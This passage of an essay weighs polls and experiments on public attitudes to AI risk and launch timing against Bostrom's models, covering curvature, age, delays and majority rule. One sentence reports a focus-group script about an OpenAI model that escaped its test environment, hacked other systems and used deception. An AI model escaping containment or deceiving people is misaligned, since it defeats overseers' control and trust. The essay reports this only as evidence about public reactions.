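Unlike the American polls, an Australian survey asked how much risk of catastrophe people would accept in return for a benefit. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports that half of the 933 respondents would not accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer. The survey's technical report dates from November 2025 (University of Queensland, *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap*, 2026), well before the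 warnings of September 2026.

Curvature alone can't plausibly explain that half. For a person with 40 years left, 20 more years are worth a risk of death of up to 33% with no curvature, or 26% with a curvature of 0.26, even if solving climate change is worth nothing. Refusing a 1% risk would require a curvature of about 0.975, or about 0.94 with a 3% discount rate, and both are far above anything in the health-economics studies. Either these respondents don't value the extra years much, or they give special weight to a catastrophe that someone else causes and that kills other people too.

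The survey also found that 94% expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, where the risk of death is about 1 in 30 million per flight. A 1% risk is 300,000 times greater, yet only half ruled it out when the question included large benefits. People seem to demand near-perfect safety when they think of AI as a product, but many seem to accept more risk when they hear about the benefits. However, the risk of a single flight is not really comparable to the risk of a global catastrophe, and people answering a question about airline standards may not have a number in mind.

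Noetel reports that 80% of respondents would support a ten-year delay in advanced AI to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%. Many of them could support it without being risk-averse. The delay raises the chance of a good launch by 4.5 percentage points, so a person who cares only about reaching the long life that a good launch would bring benefits from the delay if their chance of dying in those ten years is below about 4.5%. A typical 40-year-old's chance is below that threshold, while an 80-year-old's is far above it, since they are more likely than not to die during the delay.

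A majority also supported delays of 50 years. Most people over 40 would die before such a delay ended, so for them it amounts to giving up their own chance of a longer life to avoid a 5% risk. That is close to the extreme caution that curvature can produce only at values above 0.9, although someone thinking of her children could reach the same answer with no curvature. Noetel argues for stronger regulation and chose which results to emphasise, but the questions paired a risk with a benefit or a delay, so they are better evidence about this gamble than any question about whether AI is moving too fast.

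### Risk aversion and age

Bostrom predicts that people whose preferences are less curved should want an earlier launch, other things equal. If old and young people have the same curvature and discount, the old still accept more risk because they have fewer years to lose.

| Discount and curvature | Highest acceptable risk with 60 years left | With 40 years left | With 9 years left |
|---|---|---|---|
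| No discount, g = 0.26 | 90% | 93% | 98% |
| No discount, g = 0.9 | 27% | 30% | 40% |
| 3% discount, no curvature | 34% | 44% | 78% |
| 3% discount, g = 0.26 | 27% | 35% | 68% |
| 3% discount, g = 0.9 | 4% | 6% | 14% |

Strong risk aversion can still keep a poll from detecting the age gradient. With a 3% discount rate and no risk aversion (zero curvature), people with 60 or 40 years left would refuse a launch that is 50% likely to kill everyone, while those with nine would accept it. At a curvature of 0.9, all three groups would refuse even a 20% risk. Pollsters would then find the same caution at every age, as Pew nearly did in February. Giving extra weight to deaths from the launch has a similar effect, since it lowers the highest risk each person would accept by the same proportion.

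Most of the other polls found the old more cautious than the young. Risk aversion would have to rise steeply with age to produce this pattern. With a 3% discount rate, a person with nine years left would need a curvature of about 0.72 to be as cautious as someone with 40 years left and a curvature of 0.26. They would need about 0.80 to match someone with 60 years left.

Older people describe themselves as less willing to take risks. Using large German and Dutch surveys that followed the same people for years, Thomas Dohmen and colleagues found in 2017 that willingness to take risks fell steadily until about age 65 and more slowly after that. But people asked a general question about taking risks think of money, driving and falls, and an older person has more to fear from a fall. Their answers can't be converted into a curvature for years of life, and nobody has shown that this curvature nearly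 triples between middle age and old age.

The hospital patients over 80 who would give up hardly any time for better health may be more relevant evidence. People so unwilling to shorten the little life they have left might also refuse to risk it on a coin flip. However, they were refusing a certain loss of time, not a gamble that could win them centuries of healthy life.

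## How to tell the explanations apart, and whether opinion counts against the models

All four explanations can account for a cautious majority, so another poll showing that most people want slower AI would not help to choose between them. But the explanations make different predictions about who is most cautious and what would change their minds. The table gives those predictions for five tests, assuming each explanation works alone and people in different countries have similar values and attitudes to risk.

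| Test | A launch seems too risky | People expect no benefit | People care about more than their own lifespan | People refuse large gambles | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A question promises safe AI and access to cures | Most switch to speed | Most switch to speed | Some still want delay, to keep humans in charge | Most switch to speed | Untested |
| Old and young people with the same beliefs | The old want an earlier launch | The old want an earlier launch, unless few people want to live past 90 | Little difference, or the old want a later launch | The old want an earlier launch, but the gap may be small | Untested. Without matched beliefs, the old are mostly as cautious as the young or more so |
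| Parents and people without children | No difference | No difference | Parents are somewhat more cautious | No difference | One poll: mothers leaned towards caution, fathers towards speed |
| Low and high trust in AI companies | Low trust brings caution if people think the companies are careless | Low trust brings caution | Little difference | Little difference | No link with support for regulation in seven countries. Untested for pace |
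| Enthusiastic and wary countries | Less caution where people see less danger | Less caution where people expect more benefit | Little difference | Little difference | Preference for safety is weakest in China and India. Untested for pace |

The first test is of limited use because it changes two promises at once. If a question promised both safety and cures, people who feared a catastrophe, people who expected to miss out and people who dislike gambling should all switch to speed, and nobody could tell which promise had persuaded them. Only those who want humans to go on running the world would not switch. It would be better to change one promise at a time.

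### Experiments on what people want

The evidence on trust and on countries comes from *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026). In December 2025 the two political scientists ran a conjoint experiment, in which they showed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI. Each proposal aimed either to protect people from harm or to strengthen innovation, came from either governments or technology firms, and applied either nationally or internationally. The researchers combined these features at random to measure how much each one affected people's choices.

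People chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than proposals aimed at innovation. That understates the preference, because the two proposals in a pair had the same aim about 43% of the time. When the aims differed, people chose the safety proposal roughly 60% of the time. This is still far below the majorities of about four to one in polls that ask only about caution and speed. Inattention may explain part of the difference, since the main results include people who failed a demanding attention check, and random clicking pulls the figure towards 50%.

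Respondents who saw AI as risky, unpredictable and likely to affect them personally favoured safety more strongly. The risk explanation predicts this, but Lundgren and Tallberg measured these beliefs without varying them, so something else could cause both the beliefs and the preference. Trust in technology firms had no significant link with support for regulation, which counts against distrust as a separate cause of caution. However, the analysis controlled for how risky people thought AI was, so if distrust works by making AI seem dangerous, its effect would have appeared as an effect of perceived risk.

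The preference for safety over innovation was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States, modest in India, and too small to distinguish from zero in China. Yet general support for regulating AI was among the highest in China, so Chinese respondents wanted rules but had no clear preference for rules that put safety first. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in China and India give more weight to economic growth. The results by social position only partly fit Bostrom's prediction that the poor should want more speed. Support for regulation rose with income, as he might expect, but well-educated, well-paid managers and professionals favoured safety over innovation less strongly than other people did.

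In late 2024, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues ran an experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy to test whether political messages about automation and AI change people's minds (*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, 2026). Some participants read an invented politician's statement and others read nothing. In the group that read nothing, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. An optimistic statement about productivity and new jobs lowered that share by 2.6 percentage points, a pessimistic one about lost jobs raised it by 6.7, and one that combined both raised it by 4.

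People who read the optimistic statement had taken in its argument, since they gave pro-market reasons 8.3 points more often, but most of them still wanted intervention. The combined statement most resembles the choice in a timing model, where a launch brings both a benefit and a danger, and it moved opinion in the same direction as the pessimistic statement. People may give losses more weight than gains, or the pessimistic passages may have been more persuasive. Support for intervention is also only a loose measure of caution, since intervention can include tax credits for innovation, and none of the statements offered anyone a longer life.

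Telling people that powerful AI is close seems to make little difference to the policies they support. UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) describes an experiment by Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang with 2,440 American adults, conducted in March 2024 according to ScienceBlog's *Yawning to Unemployment, Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears*. Participants read that AI capable of causing widespread job losses would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060, except for a control group that read no forecast. The forecasts as a group made people more worried about jobs but did not change their support for limiting automation, retraining workers or paying a universal basic income. The 2026 forecast was no more effective than the later ones, though it should have been if people wanted limits mainly because they thought time was short.

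Claims about longer life have been tested once, informally. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious played scripts about AI to groups of liberals and conservatives, who turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that participants did not believe many of the optimistic script's claims, including those about rapidly improving health and longevity. That supports the view that people don't expect the benefits. But the script also included promises of better food production and a patient AI tutor for every child, and people who distrust a sales pitch may reject all of it. Focus groups are also too small to show how common such a reaction is.

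Participants in the same groups supported all six proposed safety policies whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks, which suggests that fear of catastrophe is not the whole explanation. In July, the liberals found warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei fairly convincing, but the conservatives did not. For August, Engagious replaced the warnings with an account of a real incident in which an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment, hacked others and used deception. Most participants had not heard of it, many were horrified, and catastrophe no longer struck them as far-fetched. In a test with 1,063 respondents a year earlier, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) found that existential risk was the least effective theme for mobilising people, while jobs and children were the most effective.

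A deliberative poll could show what people would want if they knew more. Organisers give ordinary citizens balanced briefing materials, let them discuss the subject and question experts, and compare their answers with those of a control group. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes one from October 2025, in which 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed a Colorado law on algorithms that make decisions about matters such as work, health care and housing. Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology* summarises an earlier poll by Sveinung Arnesen, James Fishkin and colleagues, in which participants became more supportive of using AI in decision-making after they learned about specific uses.

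Learning might not have the same effect on opinions about pace. If it did, an informed public would be less cautious than today's, but the people in the dial tests became more worried when they learned more. The effect of information probably depends on what the information is, and questions about pace involve the risk that AI could kill everyone, which software that helps an official reach a decision does not pose.

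### How firmly people hold these opinions

A defender of the models could discount the polls by arguing that most respondents have hardly thought about the subject. The political scientist Philip Converse argued in the 1960s that many survey answers are close to random, because people have no opinion until an interviewer asks for one. Some of the evidence on AI fits this. In the experiment by Battiston and colleagues, only 24% of the control group knew that chatbots work by prediction. Almost 43% of all participants said they would sign a petition about automation and AI, and about 3% did.

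Estimates of risk also shift easily. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes surveys in which people estimated the chance that AI would lead to disaster, read a short argument and estimated it again. In the first survey, which listed counterarguments below each argument, people were much more likely to lower their estimates than to raise them, even though many found the arguments for danger fairly compelling. When the researchers removed the counterarguments in later rounds, the estimates rose overall.

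Opinions about AI's effects look steadier. The Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed 1,241 Americans in early 2026 and again in the summer. The correlation between their first and second answers was 0.64 for AI's likely effect on the country and 0.55 for local data centres, where 1 would mean a perfect match in people's relative positions and 0 no relation. The correlation for how often people had used AI in the past month was 0.66, so opinions about AI's effect on the country were almost as stable as people's reports of their own habits. Opposition to local data centres rose from 49% to 61% between the interviews, but random answering would not move so many people in one direction.

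Wording changes the size of the majorities more than their direction. The AI Policy Institute asked about federal oversight of AI in eight ways and found support between 59% and 78%, with oversight ahead by at least five to two each time. Many people also describe their support as strong. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* reports that in the summer of 2025, 36% of 1,509 American adults strongly favoured a temporary pause on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks, 31% somewhat favoured it, and 16% were opposed.

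The small effects in the experiments are harder to interpret. People may keep their opinions because they hold them firmly or because they skimmed the text. Menon and Zhang's participants must have read at least some of it, since the forecasts made them more worried about jobs. Most plausibly, people have a fairly settled inclination towards caution but much less settled views on what it should involve. No study has yet asked the same people about pace twice. If their opinions turned out to be weak, the polls would be a weaker guide to what people want, but that would not be evidence that they want speed.

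### A question that would separate the explanations

The Australian survey that Noetel describes came closest to testing the models, but it asked about a ten-year delay and about extra years of life in separate questions. A question that combined them might read:

> A new AI could give people a treatment that stops ageing and keeps them healthy. If governments switch it on today, there is a 10% chance that it will kill everyone on Earth. If they switch it on in ten years, the chance will be 1%. If all goes well, everyone still alive, including you, will get the treatment free. About [number] in 100 people your age will die in the next ten years. Should governments switch it on today, in ten years, later than that, or never?

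A purely self-interested person who accepts these numbers should wait if her own chance of dying within ten years is below about 10%, as it is for Americans up to their late fifties. Older respondents are therefore the most informative, because self-interest gives them a reason to choose "today", while most other motives are reasons to wait.

Researchers could give different people different versions of the question. In the second, the AI is certain to be safe. In the third, it is safe, but a company will sell the treatment at a price nobody knows yet. In the fourth, the AI is safe, but the treatment kills 10% of those who take it today and 1% of those who take it in ten years, and each person decides whether and when to take it. The table shows how a 75-year-old should answer under each explanation.

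| Explanation | Everyone shares the risk | Safe AI, free treatment | Safe AI, company sets the price | Only people who take the treatment run the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A launch seems too risky | Today | Today | Today | Today |
| People expect no benefit | Today | Today | No reason to hurry | Today |
| People care about more than their own lifespan | In ten years | Today, unless she wants humans to stay in charge | Much the same as with free treatment | Today |
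| People refuse large gambles | In ten years or never | Today | Today | In ten years or never |

If the first explanation is right, she will answer "today" in every version, because the question replaces her own estimate of the danger with a lower one. The most useful comparison is between the first and fourth versions, which give her the same odds. If she waits only when everyone shares the risk, she is either thinking of other people or objecting to anyone imposing such a risk, and we would need a further question to tell which. If she waits in both versions, she dislikes the gamble itself.

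Detecting a ten-point difference between two versions takes about 400 people per version, so four versions would need about 1,600 older respondents. Letting respondents choose among dates also avoids people's tendency to agree with any statement that sounds reasonable. Another remedy is to mix statements that point in opposite directions, as *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) does to measure support for slowing AI.

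The main difficulty is that respondents may not believe what the question tells them. Someone who has never received anything free from a technology company may ignore the promise of free treatment, so researchers should also ask how likely she thinks she would be to get it. Häggström expects that the average person, offered a thousand years of life in return for some risk of an AI catastrophe, would not believe the offer and would not name even 1% as an acceptable risk. If he is right, many people would choose "never" or refuse to answer, and researchers would learn more by asking why.

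### What each explanation would mean for the models

If people want slower AI because a launch today seems too dangerous, their reasoning is consistent with the models, and the only possible disagreement is over how dangerous a launch would be. A majority has no special authority on that question. If researchers could show that the probability of catastrophe was 1%, a modeller should use 1% regardless of the polls.

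Disbelief and distrust also concern the models' inputs, but the public knows more about some inputs than others. Most respondents can only guess whether a superintelligence could stop ageing. Whether ordinary people would get the treatment depends on laws and prices, and patients who have fought insurance companies may judge that better than philosophers do. Governments can also change this input. If they credibly guaranteed access, people who objected only because they expected to miss out should want an earlier launch.

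A person may also believe in longer life but doubt that it requires superintelligence. Bostrom writes that if people became confident that ordinary medicine would slow ageing by 90% within five years, it might make sense to delay launching superintelligence for 50 years, since most people now alive could expect to survive the wait. One critic in the online discussion of his paper complained that he modelled safety research in great detail but never estimated how likely such medical progress was. The complaint is fair, and anyone who expects medicine to advance quickly without superintelligence has a self-interested reason to be patient.

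Unlike the other inputs, curvature describes what people want, so a modeller has to learn it from them. If people consistently refused gambles that Bostrom's curvature values imply they would accept, the models should change. The refusals would have to be consistent because a person who refuses a small risk of death to gain centuries of life, but would accept the same risk from a life-saving operation, doesn't give the modeller a single curvature to use.

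If people care about more than their own lifespan, the calculations can be correct and still leave out much of what matters to them. Matthew Barnett, who argues for accelerating AI, would give little extra weight to the survival of humanity as such. He writes that an AI that killed everyone would be a disaster for the eight billion people now alive, but that the future would not be empty, because AI systems could then build their own civilisation. He thinks the usual case for delay rests on an unstated preference for the human species. One reader acknowledged having this preference, saying that human civilisation mattered more to them than an AI civilisation that had killed everyone. Barnett addresses his argument to impartial utilitarians, and it doesn't show that existing people lack the preference.

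### When a majority and the total disagree

A delay can be good for most people and still be bad for people now alive taken together. The ten-year delay that 80% of Australians supported would cut the probability of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%. But at 170,000 deaths a day, about 620 million of today's eight billion people would die during the wait. An expected 7.6 billion people would survive an immediate launch, while about 7.34 billion would live until a launch in ten years and survive it. By that count, the delay would deprive about 260 million people of a much longer life.

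Yet most people under about 45, who make up more than half the world's population, are better off waiting, because their chance of dying in those ten years is smaller than the fall in risk. A purely selfish electorate could therefore vote for the delay by a large majority, even if every voter understood the models perfectly. The delay would mainly harm the old and the sick.

A planner who adds up years of life would overrule that majority, and so would one who gives extra weight to people who are worse off. According to Bostrom, that extra weight makes the best launch date earlier still. Someone who favors majority rule might let the majority decide, as electorates often do when a policy is bad for the old. The person-affecting view does not settle whether to overrule the majority, because it specifies whose interests count but not how to weigh a large loss for a minority against a small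 gain for everyone else.

Barnett compares total expected deaths. He would accept a one-year delay that cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that cut it by one. He says nearly a billion people would die in those ten years. At the present rate it would be about 620 million, but his conclusion still holds, since one percentage point of risk is equivalent to 80 million expected deaths. He concedes that his case depends largely on the risk being low. He thinks it is low, and that delay would do little to reduce it, because aeroplanes, lifts and anaesthesia became safer through wide use and not through a pause. The comparison is weak because people could learn from accidents with those technologies, but nobody would survive extinction to learn from it.

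### Who should decide

The polls could also diverge from the models because people misjudge what is good for them. An 80-year-old who wants AI slowed might be like a patient who refuses an operation because she greatly overestimates the danger of anaesthetics. The models would then be right about the 80-year-old's interests, and her answer would be no evidence against them. None of the experiments shows that such mistakes are common. To show this, researchers would need to find that older people come to want an earlier launch after learning more about the risks and benefits.

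Even a correct model does not give anyone permission to act on it. A surgeon who is right about the odds still may not operate on a competent adult who refuses. Häggström objects that Bostrom's analysis is almost entirely about people's well-being and hardly considers their preferences. An advocate of speed could reply that people are confused and that their true preferences match the models. Häggström calls this paternalism. He rejects it when it means accepting a 95% risk of killing everyone for a chance at very long lives, though he does not reject all paternalism.

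Oliver Habryka, the LessWrong critic, thinks a policy analysis should start from how people would want humanity to decide, and says that counting only the welfare of people now alive is far from that. Bostrom answers that societies usually decide on a much narrower basis than his, because voters and governments care little about people who might exist in future millennia and relatively little about people now living in other countries, whom his models count in full. He adds that philosophers routinely work out what follows from a theory without endorsing it.

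Bostrom is right that a policy based on his models would be more generous to foreigners than most governments are. But that doesn't justify leaving out what voters do care about. A government that neglects foreigners may still want its own country to exist in 200 years, and Habryka complains that the models give this wish no weight.

Barnett thinks those who want delay must justify it. He argues that a pause would gravely harm billions of living people by holding back medical progress, and that readers who support one tend to avoid thinking about this harm, although they and their parents would suffer it. One participant in the discussion objected to the word "harm", arguing that a factory that gives someone cancer harms her, but a scientist who retires a year before finding the cure does not. Barnett replied that a pause is more like holding a gun to a surgeon's head, because the government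 uses force to stop people who are trying to help. The participant agreed that threatening the surgeon would harm the patient, but denied that forcing a scientist to retire harms everyone who might have used the discovery.

The distinction affects how much authority a majority has. Most people accept that voters may decline to fund a cure, but many would deny that voters may forbid a dying person from trying one. Launching superintelligence fits neither case well, because the cure would endanger people who did not ask for it. Governments already forbid treatments that endanger bystanders, and do not usually regard such bans as attacks on the patient.

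Häggström demands the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. He does not require unanimity, which he says would amount to a complete ban and might be "a bit much" even for him. The American polls suggest that no such majority exists in the United States today, and nobody has polled the world on the question. His rule also requires consent for a launch but not for a delay, though some people who would have voted for the launch will die during the delay. He could defend this by pointing out that the survivors of a delay can still choose, whereas nobody would be left to choose after a failed launch. That gives the young a strong reason to accept his rule, but a person with two years to live would lose the choice either way.
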